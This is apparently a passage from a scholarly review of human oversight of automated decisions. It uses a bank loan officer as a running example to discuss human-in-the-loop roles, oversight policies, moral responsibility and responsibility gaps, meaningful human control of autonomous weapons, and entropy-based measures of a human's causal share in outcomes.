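However, mandatory approval does not give the officer any more power over the result. In both versions that count as trivial monitoring, she can stop the refusal but cannot grant the loan. Baum and Laux's "gate" category groups her with the colleague who chooses the loan terms and the one who answers a series of questions, both of whom can bring about a different decision. Judging the officer fairly requires both classifications, because one shows whether the decision depended on her taking part and the other shows whether any answer of hers could have produced a better one.

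### Nine reasons for having a human

Neither classification covers the bank's reason for wanting a person there. Crootof and colleagues sort humans in the loop by purpose and identify nine roles that a lawmaker might have in mind. Their list is illustrative, and one person may fill several roles at once.

| Role | Example |
|---|---|
| Corrective | A doctor adjusts a program's estimate of a treatment's risk because the patient refuses blood transfusions |
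| Resilience | A pilot takes over when the autopilot puts the aircraft into a dive |
| Justificatory | An official gives a prisoner reasons for refusing parole, which the prisoner can contest |
| Dignitary | A judge passes sentence even though software might predict reoffending more accurately |
| Accountability | A physician has the final say over a program's recommendation and answers for the treatment |
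| Stand-in | An agency appoints a reviewer to show that it has done something about automation |
| Friction | A trader must approve each high-frequency trade, which slows the trading down |
| "Warm body" | A driver stays in an automated truck so that the job survives |
| Interface | A tax adviser enters a client's details into a program and explains the result |

The corrective role covers plain errors, rules that fit an individual badly, and bias. Crootof and her co-authors illustrate plain errors with MIDAS, a system that Michigan used to accuse people of unemployment fraud. A later audit found that 93 per cent of the accusations were wrong. Where a human had reviewed the case, the error rate was 44 per cent, which is much lower but still very high.

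The roles require different powers. Somebody who corrects errors must be able to change the outcome, while somebody who gives reasons must understand how the machine reached its decision but need not be able to alter it. Crootof and colleagues observe that "mere powerless presence" may be enough to absorb liability. Friction works best with a gate, because mandatory approval holds the bank to the officer's pace, whereas a veto window delays each letter by an hour without limiting how many go out. That slowness is dangerous in an emergency, so resilience requires a switch that somebody can use immediately.

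A set-up designed for one role can work against another. Keeping doctors in the loop to save their jobs harms patients if the doctors make more mistakes than the program would alone. A bank officer who adjusts every decision to the applicant's circumstances may correct some bad refusals, but the bank loses much of the benefit of treating similar cases the same way.

Giving reasons can also get in the way of correcting errors. Crootof and her co-authors cite a 2021 study which found that people regarded legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved. A human who explains the decision might make it more acceptable whether or not the explanation is accurate. Suppose an officer telephones the woman recorded as sixteen and tells her kindly that the bank has to be careful with young borrowers. If that satisfies her, she won't complain, and her complaint was the likeliest way for the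 bank to discover the typing error. (In practice she would probably ask what the officer meant by "young", but many errors are harder for an applicant to spot.)

People do not always admit which role they want the human to fill. Crootof and colleagues note that professionals often defend their jobs by arguing that somebody has to catch the machine's errors. Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age*, an overview of American legislation, describes human-in-the-loop provisions as a vital protection for workers who might otherwise lose their jobs. One example it gives is a 2026 Washington law that requires a physician to review certain algorithmic decisions. A supporter could also defend that requirement as a protection for patients. The purpose matters because a more accurate program would address the worry about patients but would not protect physicians' jobs.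 Crootof and colleagues therefore want regulators to state the intended role or require designers to state it. They suggest lighter scrutiny for designers who defend their answer well, and fines or a presumption of bad faith for those who refuse or mislead.

### Three kinds of oversight policy

Existing policies rarely go into such detail. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, sorted 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents by the principle each emphasised.

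Twenty of them restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. The EU's data protection law is the best-known model. Argentina and Kenya prohibit such decisions by default, while Brazil and Uganda allow them but give the people affected certain protections. A common protection is the right to ask a human to review the decision afterwards. In Baum and Laux's terms, this is an asynchronous switch that works only if the affected person triggers it, and Green objects that many people have neither the means nor the knowledge to do so.

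Another fourteen documents emphasise human *discretion*. Canada requires a human to make the final decision in federal agency cases that are likely to have a high impact. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a tool scores reports of child neglect, officials defended it by stressing that supervisors have "full discretion" over which reports to screen in. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted risk scores in criminal sentencing on similar grounds. The people in these examples are gates, and they have a real decision to make because they can decide against the score.

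The remaining seven policies require "meaningful" human involvement, to exclude token reviewers. None defines the word precisely, but Green finds that they share three elements. The reviewer must have the competence and authority to disagree with the algorithm, must understand how it works, and must weigh all the relevant information instead of depending on the algorithm's advice. The authority to disagree corresponds roughly to a real query, and weighing all the information corresponds to complementary judgement. Understanding has no counterpart in either classification, since a real query need not reveal what the software does with the answer.

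Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision. The standard example is a judge deciding whether to follow a recommendation to release a defendant. Baum and Laux would call this judge a gate, not an overseer. Much of Green's evidence that people oversee algorithms badly concerns such judges, so it does not show that a well-prepared switch would do equally badly.

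Green also objects that these policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and vendors shift blame to front-line staff. Under Green's alternative, an agency would have to justify the algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned form of human oversight works, and could not use it until the public had reviewed and approved the justification.

### "Humanwashing"

The phrase "human in the loop" still appeals to policymakers and companies. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, writes that a human in the loop is quickly becoming the default safeguard in American policy on AI in government, and calls the logic "intuitive and politically reassuring". Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that companies and commentators use the phrase as others use green labels, to present a product in the best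 light without disclosing its drawbacks. Companies have a further incentive to use it when a law applies only to decisions without human involvement, since they can then escape the law by mentioning a human.

Part of Wilson and colleagues' case is that the word "loop" makes a person who merely receives information sound like one who is in control. Keeping a colleague "in the loop" means giving them information, normally without expecting them to act, whereas an engineer's control loop also sends instructions back to the machinery. Wilson and colleagues add that decision systems contain no real loop, because the outcome does not routinely return to where the information came from.

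That is true of the officer who confirms letters, but not of the credit director. When the director resets the cut-off score in response to the default figures, the results of past decisions feed back into the system, which closes a loop in the engineer's sense.

Wilson and colleagues recommend testing any claim that a system has a human in the loop by asking whether the person takes part in training or in decisions, what effect they have, and whether there is evidence of it. Wilson and colleagues suspect humanwashing if the person takes part in decisions with no evident effect. This test works well for the corrective role. But anyone who applied it only to the outcomes of decisions would wrongly suspect humanwashing when an official explains a refusal of parole. The official doesn't change the decision, but the explanation gives the prisoner something to contest. The evidence has to fit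 the purpose the person serves. If a bank employs an officer to catch errors, it should be able to say how many wrong refusals she has stopped. If it employs her to give reasons, it should be able to show that applicants have used them to challenge a decision.

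## What a person must know and control to be morally responsible

People have an excuse for an outcome if they could not affect it, or if they could not have known what they were bringing about. A loan officer who is kept in the loop may have either excuse when a refusal turns out to be wrong, depending on her powers, what her screen shows her and her workload. The bank may keep her there mainly to have somebody to blame, but that does not affect whether she deserves the blame.

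### Control and knowledge

Porter and colleagues state these two conditions for moral responsibility in a form that suits automated decisions. The *control condition* requires that a person helped to cause the outcome voluntarily and without undue pressure. The *knowledge condition* requires that they did not act in ignorance and could have foreseen the consequences. Someone who meets both conditions owes an explanation for the outcome, but deserves blame only if they also fell short of a moral duty or of the care that others could reasonably expect.

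The officer has an hour to stop the letter refusing the woman recorded as sixteen, but she cannot grant the loan. At most, she is to blame for letting the letter go out when she had reason to doubt it. Even then, stopping it could have saved the flat only if a colleague had reopened the case. She might have had reason for doubt if her screen showed a photograph of the woman, but not if it showed only a name and a score.

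Requiring an officer to sign every letter ensures that none goes out without her involvement, but it gives her no new information about the applicant and may leave her less free. Porter and colleagues think it unfair to give people duties that are unfeasibly demanding or that conflict with their other duties. For example, they consider it unfeasible for a person to take over an autonomous vehicle safely in under ten seconds. If the officer must read every file carefully and also confirm three hundred letters by the evening, she cannot fulfil both duties. If her manager punishes people who fall behind, much of the blame for a letter she confirms carelessly belongs to whoever set the quota.

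The officer comes closest to meeting both conditions in a real exchange with the software, when it prompts her to explain how a sixteen-year-old can have twelve years of tax records. The question alerts her to the mistake, and her answer can get the woman her loan. If she types "unclear" because she wants to go home, she has no excuse. But if the questions don't concern the mistake, she still has the excuse of ignorance.

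A person can also be responsible for one feature of a decision and not for another. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) discusses Herbert, a fictional personnel executive who rejects a candidate because an accredited program recommended doing so. The program is biased against Black women, but Herbert has good reason to believe it is not. Baum and colleagues, who devised this version of the case, argue that he is not to blame for the discrimination because he was in no position to know about it. But if he had also ignored an excellent reference in the candidate's file, he could be to blame for that.

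Ignorance excuses people only if they are not at fault for being ignorant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the Therac-25, a radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s. One operator testified that she had become used to its many cryptic error messages, most of which did not involve patient safety. She ignored them, and so did not notice that the machine was set to overdose a patient. She was inattentive, but the frequent irrelevant messages had led her to ignore warnings. A loan officer who has the whole file, plenty of time and no false alarms would have less excuse for not looking.

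### The conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) asked a different question, namely when a person who supervises an AI system actually reduces its risks. They proposed four requirements, which are similar to the conditions for moral responsibility.

| Requirement | What the person needs | Classical condition | How the loan officer might lack it |
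|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects | Control | Her stop button does not work, or nobody acts when she presses it |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the situation, including how to reduce the risk | Knowledge | Her screen shows only a name and a score |
| Self-control | The ability to choose any available course of action and carry it out | Control, in the sense of acting freely | After two hundred letters she can no longer concentrate |
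| Fitting intentions | The intention to reduce risks, with due regard for other interests | None | She cares only about meeting her quota |

According to Sterz and colleagues, anyone who has causal power over the system and its effects, epistemic access to the situation, and self-control is morally responsible. An effective overseer, on their account, is a morally responsible person who also has fitting intentions. For example, someone who sabotages a university's admissions software to keep out people of colour is fully responsible but is not an effective overseer.

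If they are right, a bank cannot save money by employing an officer who can fairly be blamed for mistakes but cannot prevent them. To be blameworthy for a wrong refusal, she must have the same powers and information she would need to stop it. If the bank withholds them, it can still name her in its records, but she will be a moral crumple zone, absorbing blame for a system she barely controlled.

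The equivalence has a weak point, because Sterz and colleagues define epistemic access as *having* sufficient knowledge. Read literally, this means an officer who could open the file but never does would not be responsible, because she lacks that knowledge. Porter and colleagues avoid this problem by including what a person could reasonably have foreseen.

Boredom raises a similar difficulty. When a system works reliably, people can rationally attend to other things, and after a long period without bad consequences they may become careless. Sterz and colleagues say one could regard this as either a loss of self-control or a change in the person's intentions. The difference matters for blame because the officer has an excuse if the work is so dull that no normal person could stay alert, but not if she has merely stopped caring.

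Sterz and colleagues also warn that making people explain their decisions can backfire. An officer who expects questions may read more carefully. But if she must file a report only when she overrides the software, she may let a bad refusal stand because she cannot think of a good enough explanation for changing it.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

Sometimes nobody seems to meet the conditions. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines which learn would make such cases common, and Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, extended the argument to weapons. Together their reasoning runs as follows:

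1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough knowledge of its behaviour and enough control over it.
2. Some machines keep learning while in use, so their makers and users cannot predict or control everything they do.
3. Such behaviour can cause harm even when no maker or user has been negligent.
4. The machine cannot be morally responsible either.
5. Therefore nobody is responsible for some of the harm.

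To support the first step, Matthias describes how responsibility normally passes from maker to user. An operating manual describes how a device will behave, and a user who follows it takes control. If you burn your house down with a candle, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. A machine that rewrites its own rules has no complete manual. Matthias imagines a lift system that learns by trial and error and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually reach a minimum, but nobody can control this particular wait by means of that proof.

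Matthias dismisses the idea that a human could check the machine's output. One of his examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas without an experienced pathologist. If an expert were available to check every diagnosis, he argues, nobody would need the program. This argument does not apply to a bank, which has officers who can judge loans and uses software to save their time. An officer could check the software's decisions, but the more time she has for checking, the less time the bank saves.

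The software that refused the woman recorded as sixteen applied an age rule exactly as somebody had written it. It learned nothing, so this is not a case of Matthias's kind. If nobody seems responsible for the refusal, that is because the clerk, the programmer, the credit director and the officer each contributed a little. Philosophers call this the problem of *many hands*, and it is older than machine learning. In the Therac-25 case, investigators found software errors, poor testing, bad interface design and a weak response to accident reports, and concluded that it was hard to blame any single person.

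In Sparrow's example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers it knows have laid down their weapons, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and in any case they control its choices no more than parents control those of their adult children. The commander accepted a risk by deploying it, as with artillery shells that may land off target, but unlike a shell, the aircraft chose what to hit. Punishing the machine would make sense only if it could suffer in a way that moved us as human suffering does.

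Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders do not control them, but not mature enough to be responsible for what they do. The comparison also suggests a reply. An officer who sends armed children into a village may not control whom they shoot, but he is gravely to blame for sending them, because that decision made killings likely.

### Meaningful human control

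That earlier decision is central to the answer in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). The paper builds on a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people are responsible for an action if the process by which they decided on it responds to reasons and is their own. A phobia can stop someone from responding to reasons, while brainwashing leaves them with a process that is not their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat machines as part of the process by which people decide, and derive two necessary conditions for human control of the whole arrangement.

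The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to people's relevant moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them, so that it would behave differently if those reasons or facts were different. An image classifier that appeared to distinguish wolves from huskies failed this condition. It was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

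The moral reason for the bank's age rule is presumably to protect children from debts they are too young to take on. The software tracks the *recorded* age, which usually matches the real one. This woman's recorded age is wrong, so the software refuses an adult for a reason that applies only to children. The bank could improve tracking without involving an officer by making the software compare dates of birth with tax records. Its staff are also part of the system, so it could instead improve tracking by giving an officer the photograph and time to look at it.

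Tracking does not guarantee good conduct. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a weapon can satisfy the tracking condition by serving a commander's unlawful plan. Kozlovski points out that reasons may also fail to favour any one option. For example, one applicant might have a high income and a poor repayment record, while another has the opposite. The software can then take account of every relevant reason and still have no rational basis for choosing between them.

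The *tracing* condition requires at least one human involved in designing or using the system to be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be able to understand that others may legitimately blame them for those effects. The idea comes from cases such as drunk driving, in which the driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash but is responsible for having chosen to drink.

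The officer who sees only a score may well fail this condition. But if the credit director knows that clerks sometimes mistype dates, that the age rule overrides everything else and that officers cannot see the file, she could have foreseen this kind of refusal and ordered a check. She also knows that customers would be right to resent her for not doing so. Responsibility then traces back to her, although she has never heard of the applicant. It could equally trace back to a designer. Having a person in the loop, even one who confirms every letter, is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to meet the tracing condition.

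The same person must have both kinds of understanding. Suppose the programmers know that the age rule is crude but assume that catching mistakes is the officers' job. The officers accept this, but wrongly believe that the software verifies dates of birth. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same situation among weapons programmers and military commanders, and conclude that it creates a responsibility gap. The bank could not fill this gap by putting a director's name on a form because, as Kozlovski explains, tracing requires the responsible person to have suitable training and a practical way to act.

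The officer has some duties too. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that pilots should check in advance whether their equipment will let them do what they ought to, and that designers should make such checks possible. If an officer notices on her first day that she cannot see dates of birth and says nothing for a year, her silence makes her partly responsible for the refusal.

### Four different gaps

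An applicant may still lack an explanation after somebody has been found to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, separate several problems that earlier writers tended to treat as one. Matthias and Sparrow were concerned with a *culpability gap*, in which nobody deserves blame for a harm. In a *moral accountability gap*, people cannot explain their conduct to each other, as when a doctor cannot tell a patient the reasons for a computer-assisted diagnosis. In a *public accountability gap*, citizens cannot get an explanation from a public body, perhaps because its decisions now depend on private software contractors. Only this last gap clearly concerns accountability in Bovens's sense, since a patient who asks for reasons may have no power to impose consequences.

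The *active responsibility gap* arises before any harm occurs, when people who design or use a system do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on human oversight, offers some indirect evidence. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable about the situation than those with one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. The experiment measured how participants felt, so it cannot settle whether they were responsible. But an officer who believes that nothing she does affects the refusals has little reason to look for mistakes.

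A measure that closes one of these gaps may leave the others open. The credit director may be to blame for the missing check, but the officer who answers the phone still cannot tell the woman why the bank refused her. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore criticise lawyers who expect new liability rules to solve the whole problem, and engineers who expect the same of explainable software.

### Whether the gap exists

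Harm that is nobody's fault is not new. Matthias himself describes a technician who steers a vehicle on Mars during a sandstorm, with a twenty-minute signal delay, and loses it in a hole. Nobody blames the technician, and society shares the cost, as it does for other accidents through taxes and insurance.

This suggests a strong case against the responsibility gap. Suppose a bank tests its software properly and knowingly accepts a low error rate. If accepting that rate was reasonable, an error within it is bad luck and nobody is to blame. If it was unreasonable, the people who accepted it are to blame. Neither case requires a new concept of responsibility.

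*The Start Button Problem* (Calderonio, 2025) lists the philosophers Daniel Tigard and Peter Königs among those who reject the gap. Tigard argues that moral responsibility is a flexible practice that can accommodate new technologies. Porter and colleagues describe a version of this view in which machines can be responsible in a weak sense and people can "sanction" them by controlling, retraining and managing them. Königs questions when gaps would occur and why they would matter. If a bank compensates the woman, corrects its records and adds a check, it is not obvious what she loses by having no individual to blame.

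Retraining a model may prevent another mistake, but it doesn't express blame to anybody who can understand it. Nor does changing the model's settings punish it, because, as Sparrow argues, a machine that cannot suffer cannot be punished. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that responsibility gaps matter because they affect incentives. If designers, managers and users routinely have a good excuse, they have less reason to be careful, and victims are less likely to receive compensation. Legally requiring the bank to pay could solve much of this problem, but it would not give the individuals inside the bank the same reason to take care.

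The critics are most convincing when harm results from a risk that somebody understood and reasonably accepted. Their argument is weaker when nobody assessed the risk because everyone assumed that somebody else had. In that case the bank's managers may be to blame for organising the work badly, but only if they could have known that it was badly organised.

Another proposal is to let someone take on responsibility in advance. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything done in a war. They argue that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for what autonomous machines do. This weakens Sparrow's objection that it would be unfair to hold commanders responsible for a machine they cannot control, because a general who was free to refuse the role and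 accepted it has less cause for complaint. A bank could similarly commit to explaining every wrong refusal and compensating the applicant, regardless of fault.

Such a promise can create a duty to answer and to pay, but it cannot make someone guilty of a wrong they did not commit. Parents who promise to pay for any window their child breaks owe the neighbours money when it happens, but they did not break the window themselves. A volunteer who did nothing wrong is a poor substitute for the culprit a victim's relative may want. The promise may still help prevent harm, since a general who must answer for every killing has a strong reason to refuse a weapon he does not understand.

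### Weapons and command responsibility

The demand for human control is strongest in war because mistakes there can be unlawful killings. Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if somebody can be held responsible for the deaths it causes. He considers this the minimum respect we owe an enemy, and thinks grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. There is also a practical reason, since the laws of war require people to distinguish soldiers from civilians, and nobody can enforce those laws without identifying who broke them.

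Sparrow accepts that requiring an operator to approve each use of lethal force would avoid the problem in the short to medium term. But he expects armed forces to abandon the requirement, because combat is becoming too fast for human decisions and because an enemy can attack the communication link between operator and weapon. Even operators who approve each attack may depend on a machine to identify the target. Walker-Munro and Assaad (2022), in *The Guilty (Silicon) Mind*, imagine a pilot who attacks a convoy that sensor drones have identified as a military target, but which is full of refugees. The pilot controlled the attack, but whether he meets the knowledge condition depends on what else he could have checked.

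A case from 1988 shows how such dependence can spread. The American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a military aircraft and shot it down, killing all 290 passengers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that two nearby warships had correctly identified it as civilian. Their captains did not dispute the cruiser's identification, because they thought its advanced Aegis defence system gave its crew information they lacked.

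International criminal law already holds some people responsible for killings they neither carried out nor ordered. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, sets out this *command responsibility*. Military commanders are criminally responsible for crimes committed by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent them, stop them or refer them for investigation. These requirements are versions of the control and knowledge conditions for moral responsibility.

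The doctrine of command responsibility does not transfer easily to autonomous weapons, because it presupposes that a subordinate has committed a crime, and a machine without criminal intent cannot commit one. A commander who deliberately uses an indiscriminate weapon against civilians is guilty of their own crime, so the doctrine is not needed to hold them responsible. The hard case is a commander who had good reason to expect that the weapon would operate lawfully.

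Scholars disagree about whether a person must exercise control at the moment of attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report that Peter Asaro and others require an operator to decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Roorda thinks commanders can keep enough control by following proper targeting procedures before they deploy a weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control can be exercised from a distance, but doubt that existing procedures are enough. Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, has listed what a general would have to consider, including the weapon's accuracy, the presence of civilians, the risk of hacking and whether staff could switch it off in time. A commander who cannot judge these things fails the tracing condition, even if they follow the procedures.

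US policy allows humans to exercise control over autonomous weapons without approving every attack. The 2023 version of the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires these weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing, training for operators, and senior review of certain weapons before development and again before deployment.

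Governments have endorsed human control more readily than they have defined it. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace the phrase "meaningful human control" to a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36. By 2014 it was a central theme of United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. Liu and Xu found that it still had no universally accepted definition and was not part of international humanitarian law. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's account of their meeting in Lima. The agreement does not cover other weapons or define control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a soldier who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on does not have meaningful control.

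## Measuring and tracing the human's share in an outcome

A soldier who fires by reflex whenever a light comes on has almost no influence on the outcome, because the light already determines it. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) quantify *causal* responsibility, a person's actual influence on what a system does, regardless of their formal duties. They hope that designers will use the measure to compare systems, and that it may eventually change how the law treats operators who had little influence.

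### The uncertainty that the machine leaves open

The measure relies on *entropy*, which expresses how uncertain an outcome is. An outcome *Z* whose possible values have probabilities *p* has entropy *H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, measured in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a toss of a two-headed coin has an entropy of 0. *Conditional entropy*, written *H*(*Z*|*Y*), is the average uncertainty about *Z* that remains once *Y* is known.

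Douer and Meyer let *Y*₁ to *Y*ₘ stand for the data that the machine takes in, *Y*ₐ for its analysis and *Y*ₛ for the action it selects. If *Z* is the action that person and machine together carry out, the human's share is:

Resp(*Z*) = *H*(*Z* | *Y*₁ … *Y*ₘ, *Y*ₐ, *Y*ₛ) ÷ *H*(*Z*)

Douer and Meyer measure the human's share as the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the machine's part is known, divided by the total uncertainty about the outcome. They assume that any remaining uncertainty comes from the human. The share is 0 if the machine's part completely determines the outcome, and 1 if the outcome is independent of it. For a simple recommendation system, in which the human has the final say, the formula reduces to *H*(*Z*|*Y*) ÷ *H*(*Z*), where *Z* is the outcome and *Y* is the recommendation.

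Suppose, using invented figures, that the bank's software recommends approval for half of all loans, and the officer departs at random from 2 per cent of its approvals and 2 per cent of its refusals. She also approves half of the loans, so somebody who knows nothing about a case has one bit of uncertainty about her decision. Somebody who knows the recommendation can predict her decision with 98 per cent confidence. The remaining uncertainty is −(0.02 log₂ 0.02 + 0.98 log₂ 0.98), or about 0.14 bits, so her share is about 0.14.

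Her share is seven times her rate of departure because it is a share of the uncertainty, not of the decisions. She departs from the recommendation in about twenty cases out of a thousand, and the recommendations give no clue as to which twenty. Other rates of departure give these shares:

| How often the officer departs from the recommendation | Her share |
|---|---|
| Never | 0 |
| In 2% of cases | 0.14 |
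| In 10% of cases | 0.47 |
| In 50% of cases, because she tosses a coin | 1 |
| Always | 0 |

The measure captures the part of a person's influence that can't be predicted from the recommendation, so it can't distinguish judgement from noise or from the absence of judgement. An officer who tosses a coin gets the highest possible score because the recommendation doesn't help predict her decision. One who reverses every recommendation changes the result for every applicant but scores 0, because anybody who knows the recommendation can work out her decision. An officer who checks every file carefully and always agrees also scores 0, as does one who clicks "confirm" without looking.

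The measure also does not account for the stakes of each decision. If a weapons operator overrules the machine once in a million cases, her share will be close to zero even if that one decision saves a village.

Suppose an officer notices that the woman recorded as sixteen has twelve years of tax records, realises that the date of birth must be wrong and grants the loan, as she does whenever she finds such a contradiction. If the software also had those records, somebody who knew all of its data could have predicted the correction, so the full formula, strangely, gives the officer no credit for it. The simplified formula does give her credit, because it takes account only of the software's recommendation. Anyone who quotes a share therefore has to state what they counted as the machine's part.

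Sometimes an outcome cannot be divided into separate human and software shares. Suppose the software assigns each applicant at random to one of two lending schemes, and an officer who cannot see the assignment tosses a coin to decide which scheme has money that day. The bank grants the loan only if the two match. Knowing the assignment alone does not help predict the outcome, so the officer's share is 1. Knowing only her choice does not help either, so the same calculation gives the software a share of 1.

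*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes a more realistic case, in which a person has relevant knowledge but expresses it only when an exchange with an AI system prompts it. In the paper's analysis, the information exists only in the joint state of human and AI, not in the answers the person gives alone. An example is an officer who thinks of a typing error only because the software queries the tax records.

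### What the model predicts and what people did

Douer and Meyer work out shares in advance by modelling the person and the machine as two detectors whose task is to tell targets from harmless objects. Each detector's *sensitivity* is the distance, in standard deviations, between its average readings for the two kinds of object. They assume the person is rational, knows how good the machine is and has independent information.

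Under these assumptions, the person's share falls below 20 per cent once the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the person, and approaches 0 when it is three times as sensitive. If person and machine are equally good, the share is 40 to 60 per cent when both are accurate and 60 to 80 per cent when both are poor, since a poor machine's advice is of little use. The share also rises if person and machine weigh errors differently. For example, an operator who cares far more than the designers did about sparing civilians has reason to disregard even a very accurate machine.

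The model gives the same share to an operator who must authorise each attack (Baum and Laux's gate) and one who must abort it (their switch), provided that both can overrule the machine in either direction and time does not matter. Douer and Meyer conclude that the difference between in-the-loop and on-the-loop control is not always as substantial as people think. But their rational operator always acts on a decision. If a real operator is distracted and does nothing, the attack goes ahead when it has to be aborted, but not when it has to be authorised.

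*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports two experiments that tested whether people behave as the model predicts. In the first, 60 students played factory inspectors, accepting rectangles on a screen as intact or rejecting them as defective. Defective rectangles were longer on average, but the lengths of the two groups overlapped. A red or green square showed a classification system's verdict. Each student worked with two systems, one that was right 87 per cent of the time and one that was right 69 per cent. For half of the students, the researchers increased this overlap so that those students were less accurate on their own.

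The researchers calculated each student's share from the decisions the student made. They also asked the students to rate their own contribution on a seven-point scale, with questions such as how much they had relied on the system.

| Student and system | Predicted share | Measured share | Felt contribution (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate student, weaker system | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Less accurate student, accurate system | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
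| Accurate student, weaker system | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Accurate student, accurate system | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The predictions were fairly close except for the less accurate students with the accurate system. These students should have left nearly everything to the system, but they overestimated their own ability and intervened much more. Their share was almost four times the predicted figure, and they would have done better to ignore the rectangles and copy the coloured square. Under a rule that required reviewers to have a minimum causal share, their larger share would have counted as an improvement.

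How responsible the students felt roughly matched how they behaved, but their ratings depended most on how good they thought the system was and less on their measured share. They rated another person in the same position much as they rated themselves. Nobody was harmed in the experiment, so it doesn't show how people assign blame after an accident.

In a second experiment, Douer and Meyer gave 30 less accurate students two systems that were equally good at telling defective items from intact ones. One was set to let so few defective items through that it also flagged 65 per cent of the intact ones. The model predicted a human share of 73 per cent with this system and 12 per cent with the other, because a sensible inspector would rely less on a system that gave so many false alarms. Across both experiments, the predictions correlated strongly with what the students did and felt.

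### A share in one past decision

An average over many decisions does not show how much control a person had over any one of them. The applicant who lost her flat wants to know about her own refusal, and an officer with an average share of 0.14 may have had complete control over it or none.

An older measure, by Chockler and Halpern, applies to single events and gives each person a responsibility of 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of changes, mainly to what others did, that would have made that person's action decisive. If five officers vote unanimously to refuse a loan, two would have to switch before a third officer's vote became decisive, so each has a responsibility of one third. Douer and Meyer object that this measure is deterministic, and that people and machines do interdependent jobs instead of casting interchangeable votes.

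Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, propose measures of human responsibility for past events. They begin with the Swiss bank UBS, which lost over $2 billion in 2011 through one trader's unauthorised deals. An inquiry found that the bank had failed to act on a warning from its own risk systems, and the chief executive resigned. Douer and Meyer question whether people should always have to resign for ignoring a warning, given how many false alarms such systems produce.

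For repeated decisions, the original formula is used with observed frequencies. This works only if the person and the system behaved consistently over the period, without learning or tiring. A single event provides no frequencies, so two other measures replace the formula.

One measure estimates how much of the information behind a decision came from the human. It compares three sets of probabilities, based on the system's information alone, the human's alone, and both together. It takes the distance from the combined probabilities to the system's and the distance from the combined probabilities to the human's, then divides the first distance by the sum of the two to get the human's share. Suppose an applicant's estimated chance of repaying is 20 per cent based on the software's data, 90 per cent based on the officer's telephone call, and 69 per cent based on both. The officer's share is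 then about 0.66.

The other measure scores how *reasonable* her action was by comparing the expected benefit of her choice, given everything she knew, with that of the best option. The best option scores 1, and the score falls exponentially as the chosen option gets worse. An option one unit worse scores 0.37, and one three units worse scores 0.05. The score therefore depends on the units, so an investigator who counted losses in thousands of pounds would find the officer much more reasonable than one who counted them in pounds.

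Even so, the second measure corrects a fault in the original, because a careful officer who agrees with a sound recommendation now scores well. But a careless officer who agrees with it scores equally well if she had the same information, so an investigator needs evidence of what each officer did to tell them apart.

### Whether a clearer explanation makes responsibility less clear

Chiodo and colleagues describe an "unavoidable" trade-off between explaining a decision and attributing it. In trivial monitoring and endpoint action, the human decides at the start whether to use the machine and at the end whether to use its output, which they think makes her impact clear. A more involved interaction leaves a record of questions and answers that helps to explain the result. But the machine's questions change how the person sees the case, and her answers change what the machine does next. Chiodo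 and colleagues therefore argue that even a complete log may not reveal which contribution caused a failure.

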